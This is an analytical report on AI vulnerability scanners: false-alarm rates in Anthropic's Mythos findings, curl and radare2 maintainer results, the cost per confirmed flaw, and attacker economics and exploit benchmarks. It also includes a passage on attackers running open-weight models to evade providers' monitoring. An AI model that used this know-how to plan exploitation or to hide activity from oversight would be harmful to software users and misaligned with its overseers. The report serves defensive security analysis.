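The largest set of reviewed alarms comes from Anthropic, which had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects by 22 May 2026. (Help Net Security's figure of 281 projects presumably counts something narrower.) The scans produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, found 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

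So more than a third of the alarms that the model rated serious were either false or less serious than rated. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and concluded that it was on track for nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. That estimate holds only if the 1,752 reviewed alarms were typical of the 6,202, and the company didn't explain how it picked them. If, for example, reviewers confirmed only 40% of the remaining 4,450 as serious, the total would be about 2,900. The 90.6% doesn't cover the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low.

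Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as all distinct crashes or hypotheses that the model produced "before any triage", but doesn't make clear whether the 23,019 candidates include reports that the model rejected when it screened its own work. Anthropic also hasn't published how much sound code the model examined, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate.

By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidates. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and found 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. This rate isn't directly comparable with May's, because the new total covers all severities and several Claude models. Five in six candidates remained unreviewed, and Anthropic warns that another 3,225 findings, which it sent straight to maintainers, may include false positives.

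Anthropic defines "real" generously, to include bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic discloses this and calls the number only one proxy for impact.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questioned an earlier version of the rate, 91.4%, because Anthropic's ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). That comparison is weak evidence, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, and a real flaw can wait months for a fix. Garrity's severity figures are more informative. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

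### curl: one vulnerability from five, then five from 45

Maintainers know best whether a report about their own code describes a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes how the curl team judged a scan that someone with access to Mythos ran for them in May. The scan covered 178,000 lines and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false positives that flagged documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug.

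The same report described about twenty other bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found "barely any false positives" among them. This scan's precision is therefore 20% if only vulnerabilities count, and much higher if all real bugs count. With only five claimed vulnerabilities, the 20% is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

curl was a hard target. Its developers have run automatic checks on it for years, and three AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. The report itself predicted that it would find nothing in the most heavily used parts of the code, and it didn't.

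A larger sample came in November from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects that apply. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service sent the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities, which the team sorted as follows.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The report that was completely wrong had the issue backwards, and its suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

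Of the 45 reports, 11% were right by curl's standard, but 41 (91%) described a real problem, which is closer to Anthropic's standard. The 91% rate is close to those Anthropic publishes, so its figures and maintainers' complaints may both be accurate. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. The curl team had also recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, which lowered the 11% figure.

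### radare2: 372 reports and no false alarms

The same service scanned radare2, a toolkit for taking apart and studying compiled programs. It has more than a million lines of code, and one person maintains most of it as a hobby. The maintainer, pancake, received 372 reports, tested them and spotted no false positives (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026). The maintainer had already used automatic checks for years and had fixed everything that an OpenAI tool found earlier in 2026.

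Finding no false alarms in 372 reports is compatible with a false discovery rate of up to about 0.8%. Flaws are probably more common in radare2 than in curl, but that alone is unlikely to explain the contrast between their results. At curl, the odds that a report described a vulnerability were 5 to 40, or 1 to 8. For radare2, if all 372 were vulnerabilities, the odds were at least about 120 to 1. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, an equally accurate scanner would produce this difference only if flaws were roughly 1,000 times as common in radare2, which is hard to believe.

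If any real bug counts, curl's odds are 41 to 4, or about 10 to 1, and flaws would need to be only about 12 times as common in radare2. Much of the contrast therefore probably comes from what each maintainer counts as a false alarm. The curl team separates vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, but pancake's post doesn't. The service also raised reports at similar rates in the two projects, about 250 per million lines in curl and at most 372 in radare2.

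The two scans may also have used different models or prompts. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has officially said which model the service uses, while pancake takes it to be Mythos. A prompt that pancake wrote with GPT-6.1 probably helped the model find obscure flaws in radare2.

But pancake gives much of the credit to the software around the model, which builds the program, runs it under an automatic memory check, and produces an input that triggers each fault. The reports on curl also included ways to reproduce the problems, and most of the problems were real. The curl team disagreed with the model's assessment of whether they mattered for security, which running the program can't settle.

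### Is fewer false alarms what sets Mythos apart?

In May 2026, 21 large organisations disclosed 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline. Epoch AI did not take this as proof of better searching, because spending on the search had also risen. In June, it credited Mythos mainly with producing fewer false alarms and being better at identifying which findings matter. Skill at writing exploits would help reduce false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

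Later evidence partly supports the claim about false alarms. Outside firms have confirmed more than nine in ten of the findings they reviewed, and radare2's maintainer found none to reject. Anthropic says that by May Cloudflare had used Mythos to find 2,000 bugs, with a false-positive rate that Cloudflare's team considered better than that of human testers.

None of this compares Mythos with other models on the same code, though. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that about 30% of alarms at the security company Palo Alto Networks were false, assuming that its "false positive rate" means the share of alarms that were wrong. That figure combines Mythos, Opus 4.7 and a version of GPT-5.5, and it fell once the company gave the models information about the systems they were searching. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4, which anyone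 could pay to use, was wrong in only 9 of its 44 warnings. A low false discovery rate is therefore not unique to Mythos, although Codex achieved it with very few warnings.

The evidence is weaker for the claim about judging which findings matter. Reviewers downgraded or rejected more than a third of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated serious, maintainers rate Claude's findings much lower than Claude does, and the curl team rejected 40 of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Axios reports that XBOW, a security company that Anthropic quotes praising the model's precision, also found that the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings. Other models may be worse at this, but nobody has published the comparison.

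Epoch AI also read too much into the May scan of curl. It counted four false positives, one of which was a real bug, and suggested that earlier tools had already found every vulnerability that Mythos could have found. By mid-November, curl's developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities during 2026, including the five that Anthropic's own service found. Some of those may be in code written since May. Unless all of them are, the May scan missed vulnerabilities, which is partly why it raised so few alarms.

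## What does checking cost, and who pays for it?

The curl team spent several hours on the five vulnerabilities that the May scan claimed to have found, and accepted one. Somebody else had paid for the model, so the model's price reveals little about what that one vulnerability cost to find. A better measure is the cost per confirmed flaw:

> cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of scanning everything + cost of checking every alarm) ÷ real flaws found

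Dividing the two costs separately gives an equivalent formula:

> cost per confirmed flaw = scanning price per function ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity) + price per check ÷ precision

The price of the model affects only the first term. When precision is low, the second term is usually much larger.

### Fifty dollars a check

In the example of a million functions, the scanner raised 50,085 alarms, of which 90 were real. If each check costs $50, checking every alarm costs about $2.5 million. That figure is the same for any scanner with these error rates, whether scanning costs ten cents per function ($100,000 in total) or a tenth of a cent ($1,000).

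The table also gives the cost of the three-stage cascade at these prices, first assuming that the stages' errors are independent and then assuming that a fifth of the false alarms pass every stage.

| | Alarms to check | Real flaws | Cost of checking | Cost per flaw, scanner at 10 cents | Cost per flaw, scanner at 0.1 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 50,085 | 90 | $2.5 million | $28,900 | $27,800 |
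| Three stages, independent errors | 558 | 58 | $28,000 | $2,200 | $500 |
| Three stages, shared errors | 10,457 | 58 | $523,000 | $10,800 | $9,100 |

With one stage, a scanner 100 times cheaper saves about 4% of the total. With three independent stages, it saves 77%, because checking all the alarms now costs about as much as finding a single flaw did before. With shared errors, it saves 16%. (The table leaves out the cost of running the later stages, which would be about $5,500 at ten cents per alarm.)

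The more expensive scanner can also make up for its higher price by being slightly more accurate. The extra $99,000 would pay for 1,980 checks, so with one stage the scanner only has to lower the false-positive rate from 5% to 4.8% to break even. After a good cascade, all the checking costs only $28,000, so reducing false positives can't save enough to cover the difference. The scanner would have to find more flaws, or more important ones, to justify its price.

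The $50 is an assumption, and the cost of real checks varies a lot. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at the Chinese internet company Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm from its automatic checker. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $17 to $33 per alarm. Vulnerability reports from outsiders can take much longer. Stenberg estimated that each one sent to curl took three or four people half an hour to three hours each. At the same hourly rate, a report would cost $150 to $1,200 to check.

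### From price per token to price per flaw

Fort called GPT-5.4-nano about 100 times cheaper than Mythos. This assumed that Mythos cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.6, and Fort labelled those figures "speculative". GPT-5.4-nano cost $0.20 and $1.25. The gap has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40 for a newer version, which are 40 and 32 times what GPT-5.4-nano cost in April.

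Fort also compared the small model's token price with Anthropic's "price tag in the tens of thousands of dollars". But the large sums Carlini and colleagues reported, just under $20,000 for OpenBSD and about $10,000 for FFmpeg, each covered hundreds of runs over a whole project, including the runs that found nothing.

A fairer comparison adds the cost of the review that Fort left out. At $50 each, checking the top 30 to 40 alarms from the FreeBSD scan would cost $1,500 to $2,000, at least 15 times the weekend's model bill. The total comes to roughly $500 to $700 for each of the three bugs Fort described. Anthropic's runs over OpenBSD produced "several dozen" findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. If there were 40 findings, all real, and each cost $50 to check, the runs and the checking together cost about $550 per finding.

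On these assumptions, the hundredfold difference disappears. The result is rough, and other assumptions would favour AISLE. If its reviewers confirmed ten bugs and only half of Anthropic's findings were real, AISLE's bugs would cost about $160 to $210 each and Anthropic's about $1,100. AISLE would still have a large advantage, but it would be about sixfold. The comparison also treats all bugs as equally valuable, although FreeBSD's maintainer expected little practical harm from two of AISLE's three.

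The price per token alone doesn't determine the cost of a scan, because tools use very different numbers of tokens. In the study by Li and colleagues, RepoAudit and Codex both ran GPT-5.4, but RepoAudit cost an average of $85 per project and Codex $5.38. RepoAudit scanned only the C and C++ projects, which may explain part of the difference. With the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, RepoAudit averaged $173 per project and reached $1,248 on one.

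Their figures also let us compare the cost per real flaw for the two general agents. The last row adds the assumed $50 per check.

| | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost for 24 projects | $129 | $232 |
| Warnings | 44 | 131 |
| Real warnings | 35 | 28 |
| Model cost per warning | $2.93 | $1.77 |
| Model cost per real warning | $3.70 | $8.30 |
| Total cost per real warning, with checks | $67 | $242 |

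Claude Code costs more than three times as much per real flaw once people have checked the warnings, although it looks cheaper per warning. RepoAudit does much worse. With GPT-5.4, 95% of its warnings were false, so at $50 per warning, checking alone would cost $1,000 for each real flaw.

These averages come from projects that differ widely in how many flaws they contain, and curl shows how expensive a well-searched project can be. In June, an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, probably with OpenAI's models. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, this produced 22 issues, and the curl team was by then treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. A 40-hour week at $100 an hour would cost $4,000, not counting the model or the time curl's developers spent on the other 21 issues.

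### Why curl stopped paying for reports

A company that scans its own code pays for both the scan and the checks. When an outsider scans an open-source project and sends in the results, the project's maintainers do much of the checking. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) calls this an "asymmetric cost", because prompting a model to find a problem is cheap while responding to the report is slow and expensive.

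A bug bounty, which pays people who report real vulnerabilities, can make the imbalance worse. Suppose that a report costs $1 to generate and that one in 50 earns a $500 reward. Someone who sends 50 reports spends $50 and earns $500. Checking those reports takes the recipients 75 hours, at curl's lowest estimate of one and a half working hours per report. The sender can therefore profit at a precision of 2%, which is too low for any maintainer to choose to run the scanner.

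curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026 after a flood of junk reports that had become intense during 2025. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that by April the junk was no longer a problem. The share of reports that described a confirmed vulnerability was back to at least its level in 2024, before AI-written reports became common, at around 15% or 16%. More of the remaining reports also described ordinary bugs.

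When 15% of reports identify a real vulnerability, the team handles about seven reports for each one, which takes roughly 10 to 80 hours by Stenberg's estimate of the time per report. At 5%, that would rise to 30 to 240 hours.

Ending the rewards probably wasn't the main cause of the improvement, though it may have helped. People working on more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Mozilla also describes a rapid change over a few months and attributes it to better models and better software around them. curl had also changed how it received reports twice in that time.

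Better reports didn't reduce the work. On 26 May, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. If the share of real vulnerabilities was the same as in 2024, the number of reports that were not vulnerabilities had also risen four- to fivefold. Beyond checking, each real vulnerability needs a patch and a public advisory. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, and wrote that the number of reports was putting unprecedented pressure on the team.

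### More than 4,000 reported flaws without a known fix

Anthropic pays security firms to check many of its findings before it reports them, which spares maintainers most of the false alarms. Maintainers still have to fix the flaws. In May, Anthropic wrote that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. By then it had reported 530 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, of which 75 had been patched. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones.

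Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. If that average covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, it is probably too low for all serious flaws, because those that take longer to patch are more likely to be left out.

Anthropic has published later figures for flaws of all severities, which can be compared with its totals from May.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
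|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. At that patching rate, the existing backlog would take almost four years to clear even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

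The backlog may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic said in May that it was probably undercounting patches because maintainers don't always publish an advisory. Many of the reports are also recent, and some that Anthropic sent without outside review may be false alarms.

Reviewed findings are also piling up before they reach maintainers. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 may be duplicates or already known. Anthropic calls human triage the "rate limiting step" and says limited capacity has kept many confirmed bugs from being reported.

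Delay also wastes some of the money spent on checking. Garrity found 18 entries in Anthropic's ledger for flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches.

Organisations with paid staff have coped better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Anthropic reports that customers used Claude Security, then running Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because those companies were repairing their own code.

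Cheaper scanning does not speed up patching. If the 4,458 unpatched flaws had cost a tenth as much to find, maintainers would have the same amount of work. They might have more work, because more people could afford to scan.

### Cheaper ways to reject a false alarm

The worked example assumes that people do all the checking, which is increasingly untrue. Du and colleagues tested language models on 433 alarms from Tencent's checker, 328 of them false. The models cost between a tenth of a cent and 12 cents per alarm and took between 2 and 110 seconds. The best method, which combines a model with conventional program analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs.

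If a filter removed 94% of the false alarms from the million functions and kept all 90 flaws, 3,090 alarms would remain. At 12 cents per alarm for the filter and $50 for each remaining check, the cost per flaw with the cheap scanner would fall from $27,800 to about $1,800. This estimate is optimistic because the method lost some real bugs, and the Tencent test covered only three common types of bug. False alarms in another codebase may also be harder to reject.

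Such filters can discard real flaws, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) gives the model a smaller role. The model builds a small test setting around each alarm, and a conventional analyser decides whether the reported error can occur there. On 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, this method removed 49% to 64% of the 160 false alarms, depending on the model, and kept all 40 confirmed bugs. With a sample of only 40, the method could still lose up to 7% of real bugs. Letting the model make the final decision caused the system to miss some real bugs.

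Running the program can settle whether many suspected bugs are real. Before Mythos, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found and an automatic memory check had confirmed. According to Carlini and colleagues, every one was real. Mozilla had tried having older models read its code, but they raised too many false alarms to use widely. Its current system writes and runs a test for each suspected bug and drops those it can't reproduce. Mozilla also saves effort by not building exploits. If a bug corrupts memory in a recognisably dangerous way, Mozilla fixes it on the assumption that someone could exploit it.

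Several groups measured the price of automatic reproduction in 2026, mostly on flaws that were already public.

- **Linux kernel flaws:** *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports an average of $4.00 to $4.70 per case, including failures.
- **Published vulnerabilities in various programs:** *NICE* (2026) reports an average of $0.73 and 62 minutes per attempt, with a limit of $2.
- **841 published vulnerabilities:** *FORGE* (2026) cites an earlier system that reproduced 51% at $2.77 each.
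- **617 published vulnerabilities:** Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, reproduced 83% on one benchmark and 54% on another, but their headline results don't include a price.

These tests show that an attempt can cost a few dollars, far less than an expert's time. They don't show a trend in price, because they used different flaws.

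A known flaw is easier to reproduce than a new alarm, because the agent has a public description and sometimes a published attack or the patch. The tests also included no false alarms, so they don't show how often an agent would "reproduce" one or how long it would spend trying. *NICE*'s agents stop at $2. If every alarm in the one-stage example cost the full $2, automatic reproduction would cost about $100,000. If it succeeded for half the real flaws and one false alarm in 1,000, people would have only 95 alarms left to check. With the cheap scanner, the cost per confirmed flaw would be about $2,400, less than a tenth of the original figure, but those 95 alarms would include only 45 of the 90 flaws the scanner had caught.

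Half may be too hopeful for some software. *ReproBench* (2026) asked five models to reproduce 30 known flaws from scratch, which meant obtaining the vulnerable software and getting it to run. Each model had three tries per flaw. Only 11 of the 150 model-flaw pairs earned nearly full marks for working on the real software, and 8 of those did so for the next step too. Most of the successful runs involved software that was unusually easy to get running. A tool that relied on such agents to check its alarms would discard most of the real flaws it found.

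Companies using the strongest models still pay people to check the results. According to guidance from the network company Cisco, quoted by Axios, frontier models make plausible claims that are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". Cisco's researchers got better results by requiring the models to make checkable claims and then check them.

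## Does an attacker face the same arithmetic?

To secure a program, its owner has to find and fix most of its flaws, while an attacker may need only one. A cheap, inaccurate scanner could therefore be more useful for attack than for defence. This is the best reason to think that weak models already make it easy to build an offensive pipeline, meaning software that produces a working attack from source code with little human help.

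### One flaw is enough

Suppose that an attacker checks 30 alarms, about as many as AISLE reviewed in depth after its FreeBSD scan, and that each alarm has the same independent chance of being real. The chance that at least one is real is:

> 1 − (1 − precision)^30

At a precision of 10%, which the three-stage cascade reached when its errors were independent, the chance is about 96%. At the single scanner's precision of 0.18%, it is about 5%.

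Low precision hurts attackers too. At 0.18% precision and the earlier price of $50 per check, each real flaw costs about $28,000 to find. But an attacker doesn't need high sensitivity, because they can stop at the first real flaw. In the million-function example, a defender who checks every alarm still leaves 10 of the 100 flaws in place.

For the same reason, a careless check can be enough for an attacker. A defender who relied on the $2 automatic reproduction from the earlier example would leave half of the real flaws unfixed. An attacker who relied on it would spend about $2,200 on average before reproducing a real flaw, and would get about one false alarm in the process. The attacker also doesn't have to write an accurate report, agree a severity rating or design a patch.

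Attackers who don't care whom they attack can choose software that few people have searched. If one function in 1,000 is flawed rather than one in 10,000, the same scanner has a precision of 1.8%, and 30 checks have about a 41% chance of including a real flaw.

Defenders can reduce that chance by searching first. Suppose the owner fixes the 90 flaws the scanner caught, and an attacker's equally good scanner then catches 9 of the remaining 10. About 0.018% of the attacker's alarms are real, and the chance of finding a real flaw in 30 checks falls from 5% to 0.5%. If both scanners miss the same kinds of flaw, the attacker's chance is even lower. However, the fixes protect only the people who install them.

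### From a real flaw to a usable one

Many real flaws are useless to an attacker. The attacker must be able to reach the flaw and do something worthwhile with it, and someone must build a working exploit. FreeBSD's maintainer, for example, expected little practical harm from two of the three bugs AISLE described.

Suppose an attacker can reach half of the real flaws, a fifth of those are serious enough to be useful, and the attacker can exploit a quarter of those. Under these assumptions, the attacker can make use of 2.5% of the real flaws.

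| Precision | Chance of a real flaw in 30 checks | Chance of a usable flaw in 30 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 96% | 7% |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 31% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 49% |

At 10% precision, a more skilled attacker who could exploit every serious flaw within reach would have a 26% chance instead of a 7% chance. Attackers can also improve their odds if they can tell which alarms would matter before spending time on them.

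The formula assumes that the person checking can recognise a real flaw. Someone who buys a cheap pipeline because they lack that skill may not be able to. If the buyer recognises only one real flaw in five, the 96% falls to about 45%. The junk reports curl received in 2025 suggest that many people with AI tools can't tell real flaws from false ones, or have little reason to try.

A strong model can supply some of the skill an attacker lacks. A working exploit also confirms that a flaw is real, so the attacker gets a more accurate list of flaws as well as help in using them.

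### How good are models at building exploits?

AISLE's April tests can't answer this, because none of the models built an attack. The public scores come mostly from strong models.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit-building. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

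Epoch AI also gives two reasons why some people thought the two models were equal. Some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others were too easy to show a difference between the models. This may explain the finding Schneier cited in May.

Two newer benchmarks show a much larger gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. Both give the model information about a known flaw, so neither tests whether it can find one.

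The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also ran code of its own choosing in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did this with the benchmark's standard software, although one did it twice with a proprietary scaffold. A score of 0 out of 41 is compatible with success on up to 7% of similar flaws.

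ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. Given two hours per flaw, and with some standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17%) and Opus 4.6 exploited 15 (2%). The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code, so even a perfect attacker couldn't use the rest for that purpose.

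Cheng and colleagues don't give a score for a small or open-weight model in their discussion. But Opus 4.6, a flagship model in early 2026, could exploit only 15 of 898 flaws, so a small model from the same time would probably have exploited fewer. This is the best public reason to doubt that a weak model could have run a whole offensive pipeline that spring. It applies less to easily exploited flaws, such as a missing permission check, because both benchmarks concentrate on much more technical attacks.

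An exploit is also only one part of a break-in. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalised for setting off security alerts, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

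Strong models have improved quickly since then. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the institute had built.

### What investigators saw attackers do

The clearest case of criminals using AI on a previously unknown flaw became public in May. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that planned to attack many users of a popular open-source administration tool. The group's exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check many sites make after a password. Google's analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code contained an invented severity score and textbook-style explanations.

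The analysts didn't believe that the criminals had used Google's own Gemini, but they didn't identify which model they had used, so it's unclear from this case whether a weak model was enough.

The case shows how an attack can lose value at later stages. The flaw was useful only to someone who already had a victim's valid login details. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with the exploit too. Google believes its discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack.

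Most of the other evidence concerns flaws that others had already found and published. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. In November, Google reported that an AI framework had exploited flaws without human input, but patches for them were already available, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) adds that state-backed groups and criminals were increasingly using AI across their operations.

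Base rates do little to hinder this kind of attack, because a patch or public advisory shows roughly where the flaw is. The attacker doesn't have to search a million functions or sort through 50,000 false alarms. The task is much closer to recognition, which small models do well, though the attacker would still have to build the exploit.

The attack statistics also support this. According to Google's September figures (Greig, 2026), attackers had exploited 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed between January and August, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, an increase of about two thirds per month. Monthly disclosures doubled over the same eight months, to more than 10,000. Google attributed the rise in exploitation to the fast, targeted use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software.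 One group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within the week.

VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 don't show a surge in exploitation either. Attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws on its list by the day each was published, down from 29% in 2025, Infosecurity Magazine reported. They exploited about 1.3% of the flaws that AI had helped to find, roughly the same as the rate for all flaws. Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's report, concluded that frontier models were for now more likely to help defenders.

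The 1.3% is weak evidence about what attackers can find for themselves, because it covers flaws that became public. A flaw that an attacker finds and keeps secret isn't counted until somebody notices the attack. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year over the previous four years, but this count also leaves out attacks that nobody detected. Google's experts called the May case "the tip of the iceberg", according to TechRadar.

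### Were weak models involved?

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* that Google saw attackers use both commercial and open-weight models to research vulnerabilities and write early versions of exploits. As of September, however, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline to find and exploit zero-days against real targets. That counts against the strongest version of the claim about cheap pipelines, but attackers may still be using weak models for parts of the work.

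Open-weight models aren't necessarily weak, and attackers may choose them more for secrecy than for price. Google suspects that UNC6508, a group with alleged links to China, ran open-weight models on other people's cloud computers. SiliconANGLE reports that this hid the group's prompts from commercial providers' monitoring.

Many attackers also go to some trouble to use strong models. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an organised trade in anonymous access to premium models, which relies on abusing free trials and automatically replacing accounts. The espionage campaign in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* ran on Claude Code, a strong commercial product. If cheap models did every job equally well, attackers would have less reason to risk a provider noticing and banning them. But attackers also find a hosted model easier to use than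 one they run themselves, so their choice doesn't prove that weak models failed.

This evidence is also biased. Anthropic can inspect suspicious use of Claude, and Google can do the same for Gemini, but nobody has comparable access to a model running on an attacker's own machine. Investigators will therefore find more cases involving commercial models even if attackers use local models just as often.

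### What the arithmetic implies for restricting strong models

If a weak model can already give an attacker one usable flaw at an affordable price, restricting Mythos takes little away from attackers. But it keeps a better tool from defenders outside Project Glasswing, who need to find many flaws and can't sift through thousands of false alarms. Fort's argument tends to support this conclusion.

The same arithmetic can support restricting strong models. If a strong model raises precision from 0.18% to 10%, the chance of finding a real flaw in 30 checks rises from 5% to 96%. The increase would matter most to criminals who can afford only a few dozen expert checks. An intelligence agency that can pay for 1,700 checks has about a 95% chance of finding a real flaw even at 0.18%, so a restriction would slow it down less.

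The exploit stage gives a separate reason to restrict access to models like Mythos. Even if many people can find flaws cheaply, few may be able to turn them into attacks, and a model with that skill would remove the obstacle. But defenders use the same skill to confirm their alarms. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic's response includes a verification programme that lets it block suspicious uses of its models more aggressively while approved defenders keep working. These controls don't apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

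Any advantage from withholding a model is also temporary. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. How much defenders gain from the delay depends on how many flaws they fix in that time. In early November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

Restricting the strongest models would do less to prevent attacks on published flaws if weaker models can exploit them with the help of a patch. How quickly users install updates matters more for these flaws. Faster discovery by defenders could even make this problem worse for a while, because each published fix helps attackers find a flaw that remains on every machine that hasn't installed it.
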